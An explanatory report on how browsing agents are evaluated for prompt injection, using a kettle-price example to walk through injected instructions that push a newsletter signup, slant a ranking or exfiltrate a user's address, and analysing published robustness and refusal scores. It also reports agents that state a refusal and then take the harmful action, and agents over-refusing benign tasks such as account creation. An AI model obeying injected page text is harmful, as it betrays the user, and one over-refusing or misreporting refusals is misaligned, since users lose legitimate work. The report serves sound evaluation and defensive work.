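# How Browsing Agents Are Tested Against Irrelevant and Hidden Instructions

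## Browsing agents and the instructions they meet on web pages

A browsing agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by reading web pages and clicking, typing and opening links on them. OpenAI released one, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025 and followed it that July with ChatGPT agent. Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Google's Chrome with Gemini put the agent inside the browser. Strangers wrote most of the pages these agents read, and they can write part of a page for the agent instead of for human visitors. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text or images in content the agent reads to make the agent obey the attacker instead of the user.

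Developers test how often their agents follow instructions they encounter on web pages, and publish the results as percentages. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports a score of 95% for ChatGPT agent's visual browser. Readers need to know what the developer counted before they can infer from such a score how an agent will behave on the open web. To understand the count, they first need to know how an agent comes to read a stranger's instruction.

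### One step of an agent

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) divides a browser agent into a user interface, an agent service that runs the model, and a browsing environment in which the pages load. For example, a user might ask an agent which of three online shops has the lowest price for a particular kettle, including delivery. The user types the request into the interface, and the agent service adds it to the model's context window, which is all the text and images available to the model when it produces its next output. The context window already contains the developer's standing instructions. The browser then opens the first shop's page.

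OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the model behind Operator acts on a web page. The software takes a screenshot of the page and adds it to the model's context. The model generates reasoning about what to do, based on the current screenshot and on earlier screenshots and actions, and then chooses to click, scroll or type. It outputs this action as a command, which a virtual computer executes. The software then takes another screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model judges that it has finished or that it needs the user.

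In the kettle task, the first screenshot might show a photograph and a price but no delivery charge. The model issues a scroll command, and the next screenshot shows the charge along with the top of the customer reviews. The agent did not need the reviews, but they are now in its context and can influence every later step.

Operator worked from screenshots alone. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes two browsers that ChatGPT agent could choose between for each page. The visual browser gave the model screenshots on which it clicked and typed, which suits sites with menus and buttons designed for people. The text browser gave it the page as text, which suits long documents and simple lookups.

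How an agent reads a page affects which instructions can reach the model. A page's code can contain text that never appears on the screen, and OpenAI lists invisible elements and metadata as places where an attacker might put a malicious prompt. Here, a hidden instruction is one that the agent can read but a person looking at the page is unlikely to notice. An agent that reads the page's code may pick up text that the page never displays, while one that works only from screenshots should miss it.

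Actual products do not divide so neatly. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026, one of which, Atlas, they ran both with and without its "Agent Mode". All seven could access text further down the page than the user had scrolled. Only Atlas and Claude for Chrome read elements that the page kept hidden. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed as dots, so their models were receiving more than a screenshot.

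### Why the stranger's words arrive with the user's

Once the agent has opened one shop's page, its context holds the developer's instructions, the user's question about kettles, and text written by the shopkeeper and some reviewers. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, traces the problem to this mixture. CAISI explains that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data into a "unified input", and that an attacker exploits the lack of separation by creating a resource that looks like ordinary data but contains instructions.

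A developer can mark which text is the user's request and which comes from the web page, but the marks are just more input to the model. David C explains this problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, by comparing it with an older kind of attack. In SQL injection, a website visitor types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database can never treat the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the shop's reviews.

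Developers train models to give priority to some parts of the input, and they label outside content as data. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be. His argument is about whether protection can be guaranteed, and a model could still disregard nearly every injected instruction it meets. The lack of a guarantee explains why test results are given as percentages. A correct parameterised query stops every SQL injection, while a trained model stops some share of prompt injections, which has to be measured.

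An agent also weakens the same-origin policy, which browsers use to stop a page from one site from reading or changing the content of another. The policy prevents a dubious shop's page in one tab from reading a bank account page in the next, but an agent may be able to read and type into both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas in Agent Mode to copy content from one site into a form belonging to another. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they found the preconditions for the same theft but no injection that worked, though they had not set out to develop sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair objection to the demonstration, but it does not undermine their main point that where an agent can cross between sites, the separation between them is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt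 injection.

### Three instructions on the way to a price

Suppose now that each of the three shops has a page with an instruction for the agent on it.

At the first shop, somebody has posted a review with instructions for AI agents to visit an unrelated website and sign up for a newsletter. This is an irrelevant instruction because the user asked for a comparison of kettle prices, which doesn't require signing up for a newsletter. The model can treat this mismatch as a reason for suspicion.

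The second shop's owner has written in the product description that any price comparison must put this shop first, whatever the other shops charge. This is a task-related instruction, one whose wording makes it seem part of the user's task or of the site's normal use. The owner has placed it among the kinds of statements that the agent should take into account, such as those about discounts, minimum orders and delivery. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an injection in an apartment listing makes the agent recommend that apartment regardless of what the user wanted. In such cases the agent doesn't need to click on anything unusual. The only harm is a wrong answer, which the user may have no reason to doubt.

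The third shop's page contains an instruction to enter the user's name, home address and email address in a form that goes to the attacker. These details are already in the agent's context because the user provided them at the start so that it could work out delivery charges. In other attacks, the agent would first have to find the data. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and one of them tricks it into looking for bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

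These descriptions can overlap. "Private data" describes what the attacker is after, while "irrelevant" and "task-related" describe how the instruction fits the user's request. An attacker at the third shop could present the form as a delivery calculator, which would make the instruction both task-related and an attempt to steal private data. Any of the three kinds of instruction could also be hidden or visible. So readers can't tell from a test result for "irrelevant instructions" alone whether the instructions were hidden or sought private data, and they can infer little about how the same agent would treat the delivery calculator.

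### A harmful user, a mistaken model, a hostile website

Prompt injection is one of several ways a browsing agent can do harm, and developers publish percentages for the others too. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) groups the risks by their source.

A harmful instruction may come from the user. If the user in the example had asked for the best price on an illegal drug, the agent should have refused. OpenAI found that Operator refused 97% of an internal set of harmful tasks, which included illicit purchases.

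The model can also make a mistake that nobody wanted. For example, it might overlook a delivery charge and name the wrong shop. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

The remaining possibility is a hostile website, where the user has asked for something ordinary and a third party causes the trouble. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models, also stresses that the user is not doing anything wrong in this sort of attack. The agent should refuse the drug buyer's request because of its content, but it should ignore the newsletter instruction because of where it comes from and continue with the kettle task.

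OpenAI treated prompt injection as a kind of model mistake in the Operator card, then gave it a separate heading in the ChatGPT agent card six months later. Both classifications are defensible, since an agent that obeys a stranger has also made a mistake, but the difference matters when interpreting error rates. An agent that makes 13 errors on 100 typical tasks will probably make about as many on the next 100, because ordinary web pages don't change to exploit its mistakes. Attackers, however, can try one wording after another and keep whichever works.

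In a large public competition, more than 400 participants searched for working attacks, making over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. This result does not measure how likely the next web page a user's agent visits is to hijack it.

### Counting successes

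CAISI's basic unit for scoring such attacks is the hijacking scenario. An agent working on a legitimate user task encounters data containing an attack that directs it to a different, malicious task. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. In the kettle example, the user task is the price comparison, and the malicious task might be sending the address to the attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If a tester runs 100 attempts and the agent sends the address in 5 of them, then

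attack success rate = 5 ÷ 100 = 5%

robustness score = 100% − 5% = 95%

The two figures carry the same information as long as both refer to the same event and the same unit. The event here is the agent sending the address. If a tester also counted runs in which the agent filled in the form but didn't submit it, there might be 9 successes, and the score would fall to 91% with no change in the agent. The unit matters too. Suppose the 100 attempts were 20 runs on each of 5 pages, and all 5 successes happened on one page. The attack success rate would be 5% per attempt but 20% per page, because the attack succeeded at least once on 1 of the 5 pages.

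OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios and reported a "susceptibility" of 23%, or about 7 of the 31, compared with 62% for the model without mitigations. Susceptibility here means attack success rate, so the equivalent robustness score would be 77%. OpenAI built the set from situations in which earlier versions of the model had failed at some point, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often injections in general would succeed against Operator. OpenAI also reviewed the cases by hand and judged that only one of the successful attacks was of real concern, and a separate monitor caught it.

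A developer's score of 95% means that the agent withstood 95 of every 100 test cases under the developer's rule for success. But users want to know how safe the agent is on pages that anyone may have written, when it has their address in its context and perhaps their email account open. The score can overstate that safety if real attackers write better instructions than the testers did, or try more often. It can also understate safety if the test leaves out the product's other defenses. OpenAI's 95%, for example, describes the model alone, without the product's monitors and confirmation requests, which may stop an attack that has succeeded against the model.

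## What OpenAI's published robustness scores measured

OpenAI published four prompt injection robustness scores when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, including the 95% for its visual browser. All four measure the model alone, and higher scores are better. For three of the tests, OpenAI also published results for two earlier models: Operator 4o, which ran Operator at its launch in January 2025, and Operator o3, which replaced it that May.

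| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator 4o | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so these scores do not describe the agents people use today. They still show how much a robustness score depends on the test, because the same agent scored anywhere from 67% to 99.5%. It failed at most one time in twenty on irrelevant instructions, but between a fifth and a third of the time when the attacks targeted data.

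### Irrelevant instructions in two browsers

The text browser scored 99.5% on what OpenAI calls a "challenge set". Each case put an instruction on a web page, and the agent passed if it ignored the instruction. OpenAI generated the cases synthetically, which normally means a program or a language model wrote them. If OpenAI rounded the score to the nearest tenth of a percent, it must have graded at least 182 runs, because one failure in fewer runs would have given a lower score.

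The test also covers more than its name suggests. OpenAI describes the cases as "irrelevant instructions or data exfiltration attempts" (exfiltration means sending data to someone who should not have it), but does not say how many there were of each. Readers therefore cannot tell from the overall score of 99.5% how often the agent failed on exfiltration attempts. If one case in ten was an exfiltration attempt and all the failures were among those cases, the agent failed 5% of them. If the failures were spread evenly across the set, it failed only 0.5% of them.

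For the visual browser, OpenAI used scenarios from red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Several cybersecurity organizations attacked ChatGPT agent with prompt injections, and so did OpenAI's staff, with a focus on injections that could steal data. The agent failed 5% of these scenarios, ten times its failure rate on the synthetic cases in the text browser.

OpenAI changed both the browser and the origin of the cases, and either change could account for the gap, so the results don't establish that agents are more vulnerable when they work from screenshots. Somebody who spends days attacking a product may well find better wordings than a generator does. OpenAI published results only for synthetic cases in the text browser and red-teaming cases in the visual browser. Separating the two explanations would also require running each set of cases in the other browser.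 Some attacks would not work there, such as one that depends on how a page looks, but many probably would.

The comparison with Operator is more reliable, since all three models used a visual browser and presumably faced the same scenarios. Operator 4o failed 18% of them, Operator o3 failed 11%, and ChatGPT agent failed 5%. That is a real improvement on this set of attacks, but it did not extend to data theft.

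### Attacks that go after data

OpenAI calls data exfiltration "in-context" when the stolen data is already in the conversation, like the kettle buyer's home address, and "active" when the agent has to fetch the data first, such as a bank statement from the user's email.

ChatGPT agent withstood 78% of the in-context attacks, which were aimed at data the model already had, and 67% of the active ones, which were aimed at data it would have had to fetch. All three models scored highest on irrelevant instructions, lower on in-context attacks, and lowest on active attacks.

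The active attacks worked best, which is a little surprising because an attack with more steps gives the agent more chances to become suspicious or get lost. Perhaps they worked because fetching data looks like ordinary work. Agents open emails for their users all the time, whereas signing up for a newsletter in the middle of a price comparison stands out. The red teamers may also have put more effort into the active attacks. OpenAI does not describe any attempt to make the sets equally difficult, so the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

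ChatGPT agent compares less favorably with Operator o3 than the 95% score suggests. It scored six points higher on irrelevant instructions, but two points lower on in-context theft and eight points lower on active theft. Active attacks succeeded against Operator o3 25% of the time and against ChatGPT agent 33% of the time. The three visual browser scores average 80% for ChatGPT agent and 81% for Operator o3, though this average treats the three kinds of attack as equally important. Whether ChatGPT agent is more robust than its predecessor therefore depends on the kind of attack.

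OpenAI does not comment on the decline. A more capable agent is better at carrying out instructions, including an attacker's, so Operator o3 may have avoided some thefts only because it could not complete them. The red teamers were also attacking ChatGPT agent and may have collected attacks that suited its weaknesses, which would make the set harder for it than for the older models. However, the irrelevant instructions for the visual browser also came from red teaming, and ChatGPT agent did best of the three models on those, so the way the attacks were collected can't fully explain the decline.

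Some of the decline may also be chance, but readers can't check because OpenAI gives neither counts nor confidence intervals for the prompt injection scores. Elsewhere in the same document, it reports small manual tests as counts, such as 8 passes out of 8 on tasks where the agent might share sensitive data by mistake. It also calculates confidence intervals for its tests of dangerous capabilities, and warns that they can be too narrow when a dataset is very small. The three scores for active theft would fit a set of 12 cases, of which ChatGPT agent would have withstood 8, Operator 4o 7 and Operator o3 9. The eight-point decline would then be a single case. The scores would also fit a set of 120 cases, where the decline would be ten cases and harder to attribute to chance.

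OpenAI lists an incorrect answer among the possible results of a prompt injection, but none of the four tests specifically covers it. For example, the second shop's product description could get the agent to rank that shop first. A dishonest shopkeeper might find this attack the most useful, yet even the lowest score doesn't account for it.

### Operator's 31 scenarios

OpenAI presented the July 2025 scores as results of safety training, but the scores do not show how much the training contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same model without the training. The Operator models cannot serve as that baseline because they had their own injection training and differed from ChatGPT agent in many other ways.

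OpenAI had done better on this point in January 2025, when it tested Operator on 31 scenarios under three conditions. Susceptibility was 62% without mitigations, 47% with only prompting (presumably written warnings in the model's context), and 23% for the final model, which had also been trained to resist injections. Prompting alone therefore lowered susceptibility by 15 percentage points, and the final model was another 24 points lower.

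All 31 scenarios were "automatically checkable", meaning that software could determine whether an attack had worked. This requirement probably favors attacks that leave a clear trace, such as making an agent open a link without asking, over attacks that are harder to detect automatically, such as slightly slanting a shopping recommendation. OpenAI prints one example of an attack that the final model withstood. The user had asked Operator to check their email, and one message asked the reader to fill in a survey. Operator told the user about the message and asked whether to go ahead.

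A score of 23% could mean seven scenarios out of 31, but no whole number of scenarios gives 62% or 47%. OpenAI most likely ran the scenarios several times and averaged the results. If so, the same injection might work on one run and fail on the next, because a language model's output varies even when its input stays the same.

OpenAI reused the set of 31 scenarios when it moved Operator to a new model. In an addendum to its o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) reported a susceptibility of 20% for Operator o3, compared with 23% for Operator 4o. The company had trained the new model against injections with the same datasets and techniques as the old one. The three-point difference amounts to about one scenario, so anyone reading the addendum in May would have thought the two models were about equally easy to hijack.

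Two months later, OpenAI's tests for ChatGPT agent showed a much larger gap between the same two models. Operator o3 was ahead by 7 points on irrelevant instructions, 5 on in-context theft and 17 on active theft. Unless OpenAI had changed the models in between, the larger gap must come from differences in the tests. The 31 scenarios may have contained few attempts to steal data, or Operator o3's advantage may have been in resisting attacks that nobody had collected by January.

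### What happens when testers collect past failures

OpenAI built its 31 scenarios from past failures, which are a natural source of test cases because there is little to learn from attacks that never worked on anything. But the score then depends on how the cases were selected as well as on the model, and the selection can raise or lower the score.

Testing an agent only on hard cases lowers its score. Suppose an attacker might plausibly write 1,000 different instructions, and an agent obeys 50 of them. Its robustness across the full set is 95%. If the testers keep only the 50 that worked, the same agent scores near 0% on the new test. Suppose the developer then improves the agent until it obeys only 10 of the 50. It now scores 80% on the test, but it withstands 99% of the original 1,000 instructions, provided that the changes haven't created new weaknesses. The 80% score would be far too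 low as an estimate of its robustness across the full set.

The old agent would score "somewhere near" 0%, rather than exactly 0%, because luck partly determines which failures testers see. If an injection works on one run in five, and a tester happens to see it work and saves it, the unchanged agent will probably withstand it on the next run. A model therefore tends to score better when it is rerun on its saved failures, even if nobody has changed it.

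Every scenario in OpenAI's test of Operator had succeeded against some earlier version, but only 62% succeeded against the model without mitigations. Luck may explain part of the 38-point difference, and differences between the versions may explain the rest. With mitigations, the rate was 23%. Because OpenAI published the 62% figure, readers can attribute a 39-point drop to the mitigations. Without that figure, they might have measured from 100% and attributed a 77-point drop to them.

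Selecting test cases from attacks that have already worked can also raise a score, because developers can train the model on those attacks or close relatives of them, and can adjust the prompt until none of the attacks work. The score then rises faster than the model's resistance to undiscovered attacks. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the 31 scenarios out of Operator's training. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says that human red teaming informed both the evaluations and the mitigations, so at least some of the same discoveries may have shaped both.

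After red-teamers found new attacks on Operator, OpenAI raised the share of attacks caught by its separate monitor from 79% to 99% in one day. The improvement was useful because attackers reuse what works. But the 99% covers attacks the company already knew about, and new attacks were what had lowered the figure to 79%.

So the 23% score could make Operator look less robust than it is, because the cases were unusually hard, or more robust, because they were familiar. The first seems more likely for random instructions on random web pages, since most of them would never have beaten an older version either. Familiarity is the bigger problem when an attacker keeps looking for new wordings. No single correction would make the score accurate for both situations.

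Selection also distorts comparisons between models, because a test made up of attacks that beat an old model is biased against that model. OpenAI acknowledges this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to give help it should refuse. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to beat OpenAI's earlier models, and it calls the earlier models' lower scores "expected".

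A newer model has the opposite advantage if it has trained on similar attacks. OpenAI therefore generated half the jailbreak prompts with a held-out attacker, which had supplied no training data. If a model does about as well on that half as on the other, its developer has some reason to believe that it has learned more than how to resist the specific attacks in its training data. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar split for Operator's 31 scenarios or for the four tests of ChatGPT agent.

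### Tests that the models outgrew

OpenAI changed its tests in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the ChatGPT agent launch. The new tests sorted prompt injections by where the model encounters them instead of by what the attacker wants. In the browsing test, the model had to answer questions that required web research while resisting malicious instructions planted in what it read. Another test put the instructions in the output of tools such as connectors, which link the model to services like email and cloud storage. A third test covered coding.

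These categories suited a general model with many tools. But none of the new tests measured data theft or the visual browser separately, so nobody could tell from them whether ChatGPT agent's 67% score had improved.

In September 2025, OpenAI built another test set for its Codex coding environment. Some of the attacks were meant to make the model abandon its task, and others to make it perform a particular action in a later step. GPT-5-Codex and the older codex-1 both scored 98%. The tie may mean that the two models were equally robust, or that the attacks were too weak to reveal a difference.

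OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports tests against "known prompt injection attacks" on connectors and function-calling. Function-calling lets the model run programs that a developer has made available to it. The attacker's instructions were in the tools' output.

Later documents call the two sets "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". The company describes the search and function-calling attacks as improved versions, in largely the same format but stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July 2026, has scores on both sets for several models:

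| Model | Connectors | Search and Function-Calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on Connectors fell from 35% to 3%, but the failure rate on the stronger attacks, which targeted search and function-calling, fell only from 58% to 43%. The Connectors result alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Part of the gap may come from the tools, since the tests differed in both tools and attack strength. Even so, the gap is what one would expect if a model learns to resist familiar attacks faster than it learns to resist attacks in general.

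A test is saturated when every recent model scores close to 100%, so the scores can no longer be used to tell which model is better. The Connectors test had reached this point by the spring of 2026. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant 99.0% and GPT-5.5 Instant 99.2%. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update on new versions of that model, gave the same two models 99.8% and 100.0%. OpenAI notes that it takes its comparison values from the latest versions of older models, so they can shift slightly. Both scores rose by 0.8 points between the two documents, which is four times the difference between the models that the test is supposed to detect.

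OpenAI retired both sets in September 2026, explaining that recent models had saturated them. This is plainly true for Connectors but harder to check for Search and Function-Calling. The last published scores on that set were 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.6% and 89.7% for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, so these models still failed about 5% to 10% of the time. The August update described the search and function-calling attacks but gave no results for them. GPT-6 Astra may well have saturated this set too, but OpenAI did not publish its score before retiring the set.

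It is reasonable to stop publishing scores on a test that every model passes. Developers can still run the old attacks privately to check that a new model has not become vulnerable to them again, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. But outsiders can no longer compare scores over time. A developer that replaces an easy test with a hard one may publish a lower score for a better model, so comparing ChatGPT agent's 95% with a figure from 2026 would not show how much models had improved.

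The replacements include attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI added GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how the model responds and tries again, so it is less likely than a fixed list to run out of working attacks. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its production models, so they may resist its attacks better than attacks they weren't trained on.

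## Refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions from a web page

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent lists "Safety training" as a mitigation for both harmful or forbidden user requests and prompt injection. The label covers two different behaviors. Refusing a harmful task requires the model to judge what is being requested, while disregarding an instruction on a web page requires it to judge who is making the request.

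### Four cases

A request can come from the user or from a web page, and it can be harmless or harmful. The correct response in each case is:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| From the user | Carry it out | Refuse |
| From a web page | Disregard it and continue the user's task | Disregard it and continue the user's task |

Both cells in the bottom row are the same because whether an instruction is harmful makes no difference there. An agent comparing kettle prices should ignore an instruction in a review to buy illegal drugs and finish the comparison. If it apologizes and stops, the attack fails, but the user doesn't get the comparison.

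Users can also authorize an agent to follow instructions on a web page, at least for a particular task, such as returning an item using the steps on a shop's website. The bottom row covers instructions that the user has not asked the agent to follow.

### Refusal scores and their cost

OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities, 97% of requests for prohibited financial activities, and 100% of requests to search for sensitive personal data. The company also wanted Operator to refuse some lawful tasks, such as banking transactions, because mistakes could be expensive. Operator refused 94% of these tasks in a synthetic test set.

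An agent can score well on such tests by refusing too much. On OpenAI's standard refusal test for ChatGPT, Operator and GPT-4o both avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time. The same test also measures how often a model accepts requests it should accept, a score called "not_overrefuse". GPT-4o scored 90% on this measure and Operator scored 55%. OpenAI said the difference arose because it had tuned Operator to be especially cautious for its first release.

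ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks and 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling. It also passed all 10 manual tests of whether it would refuse to use sensitive personal data to make decisions about matters like housing or credit. On high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, it refused 89%, compared with 92% for Operator 4o and 98% for Operator o3. ChatGPT agent may have become worse at recognizing these tasks, or it may have become less cautious about money in general, which would help a user who only wants to compare savings accounts. OpenAI did not publish an over-refusal score for financial tasks, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

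Over-refusal in chat poorly predicts over-refusal by an agent. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 25 items from each of several benchmarks. The model refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest, a chat benchmark for exaggerated caution, but it refused 77.8% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with tools. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found similar behavior in the browser, where GPT-5.2 refused to create an account with details the user had supplied and to post a product review the user had requested.

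### Whether chat refusals carry over to browsing

Developers trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests for years before giving them browsers. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that training still worked when the model became an agent. Its test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful behaviors. In 47, the agent has to produce harmful content and send or post it. In the other 53, the harm comes from what the agent does on a site, such as repeatedly trying to guess somebody's password. Each behavior has a matching chat version, so the researchers could give nearly the same request to a chatbot and to an agent built on the same model.

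When the researchers made the harmful requests directly, GPT-4o went along with 12% of them as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. GPT-4o was an extreme case, since the agent built on o1-preview attempted 13 of the 100 behaviors and the one built on Claude 3 Opus attempted 11. After the researchers reworded by hand the requests that each agent had refused, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the behaviors, the o1-preview agent 63, and the Claude 3 Opus agent 40. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. A GPT-4o judge classified most of the responses, with some false positives and some false negatives.

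The published version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), tests two possible explanations for the gap. The researchers put the code of a long Wikipedia page before the chat requests, and separately gave the chatbots tools, such as one for sending email. Neither change weakened refusals much, except that the long page did so for Gemini 1.5. The researchers suspect that refusal training had included too few agent tasks. Results in the 2024 version fit this idea, as four of the more cautious models refused most requests to write harmful content and failed mostly on harmful interactions, where each click can look innocent by itself.

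Some agents apologized and then did what they had just declined to do. In one run, the GPT-4o agent said twice that it couldn't assist and then moved to click the search button. *DTap* reports that GPT-5.1 often took harmful actions before writing its refusal. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 5% to 28% of the successful attacks in one agent benchmark included a refusal. A tester who reads only the agent's final message would count many such runs as safe.

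BrowserART's eight models are now old, and results for newer ones are mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks in *Enmo Safety*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognizing harm in agent tasks, in tests that score the model's actions as well as its final response. However, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which put GPT-6 Astra and other recent models in control of robot arms, found no refusals, even when the instruction was to write a prohibited slogan. Controlling a robot arm is very different from browsing, but as in the 2024 result, refusals failed in a setting that developers had probably not trained for. None of these newer tests used BrowserART's 100 behaviors, so they don't show how much of the original gap remains.

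All 100 of BrowserART's harmful requests come from the user, so it doesn't measure prompt injection. An agent could refuse all of them and still follow an instruction on a web page to sign up for a newsletter.

### Training an order of authority

To teach a model to ignore instructions in web pages, developers need a rule about which sources take priority. OpenAI uses the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current order. System messages from the model's provider come first, followed by messages from the application's developer, then messages from the user, and finally the output of tools. A web page reaches the agent as tool output, so its instructions rank last.

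Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy role i, counting down from the system message. The model narrows its options one role at a time:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A response to the kettle buyer must name the cheapest shop. If a more expensive shop's page contains an instruction to rank that shop first, no response can satisfy both the user and the shop, so the model ignores the shop's instruction. The newsletter instruction doesn't conflict with the user's request, because an agent can compare prices and also sign up for a newsletter. Taken literally, the formula would have the agent do both. Guo and colleagues presumably don't intend this, since they call tool messages untrusted. But giving web pages the lowest priority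 is not enough. The agent also needs a rule that a page has no authority to give it new tasks, which a developer could put in the system message.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) builds such a rule into the input format. It uses tags to separate instructions from data, and trains the model to treat documents and tool results only as material to read, however they are phrased. The tags are still input to the model, so David C's objection that the underlying technology doesn't enforce the distinction also applies.

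Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between instructions of different rank. A high-ranking message sets a condition, such as that the reply must contain the word "kiwi" or must not reveal a PIN. A separate attacker model then writes a lower-ranking message to make GPT-5 Mini break the condition. The attacker tests each draft, learns whether it worked, and revises it until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts. GPT-5 Mini answers the final message several times, a short program checks each answer, and the training reinforces the answers that pass.

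Recognizing danger doesn't help a model learn to include the word "kiwi", so such tasks can teach it which instructions have authority separately from which are harmful. Tasks with passwords and PINs don't separate the two as well, because a model can pass them by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. In one of them, the high-ranking message includes the password and a statement that it is not confidential.

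The effect of leaving these tasks out shows how over-refusal can improve a robustness score:

| Training | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the over-refusal tasks | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without them | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

Robustness rose by 1.6 points while helpfulness fell by 16. Someone who compared the two models only on robustness would have chosen the one that refused too much.

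With the full training, GPT-5 Mini's score on an internal prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The training also reduced unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy. This fits the hierarchy, in which a policy in the system message outranks a user's request to break it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as conflicts between instructions of different rank. Refusing harmful requests and ignoring injected instructions can therefore support each other, although a model must still understand a user's request to tell whether the policy forbids it.

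A model trained on the instruction hierarchy may not follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to a lower-ranking request, which then overrides the system message.

### When a refusal counts as resistance

If a tester puts a plainly harmful instruction on a web page and the agent doesn't carry it out, the tester records the attack as failed. The agent may have ignored the instruction because a web page has no authority to give it one, or it may have been willing to follow the page's instructions but refused this one because it was harmful. In the second case, it might well obey a harmless-looking instruction from the same page.

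A simple model separates the two. Let a be the share of cases in which the agent accepts the page's text as an instruction, and let r be the share of those cases in which it then refuses because of the content. If nothing else stops the attack,

attack success rate = a × (1 − r)

Imaginary Agent A accepts 40% of the instructions it finds in web pages, then refuses 90% of the harmful ones it has accepted. Imaginary Agent B accepts only 4% and refuses none of them. Neither agent refuses harmless instructions it has accepted.

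| | Robustness score, harmful instructions | Robustness score, harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96% | 60% |
| Agent B | 96% | 96% |

A test with only harmful instructions can't distinguish these agents, even though Agent A obeys harmless instructions ten times as often. An attacker could exploit that tendency by making a harmful request look routine.

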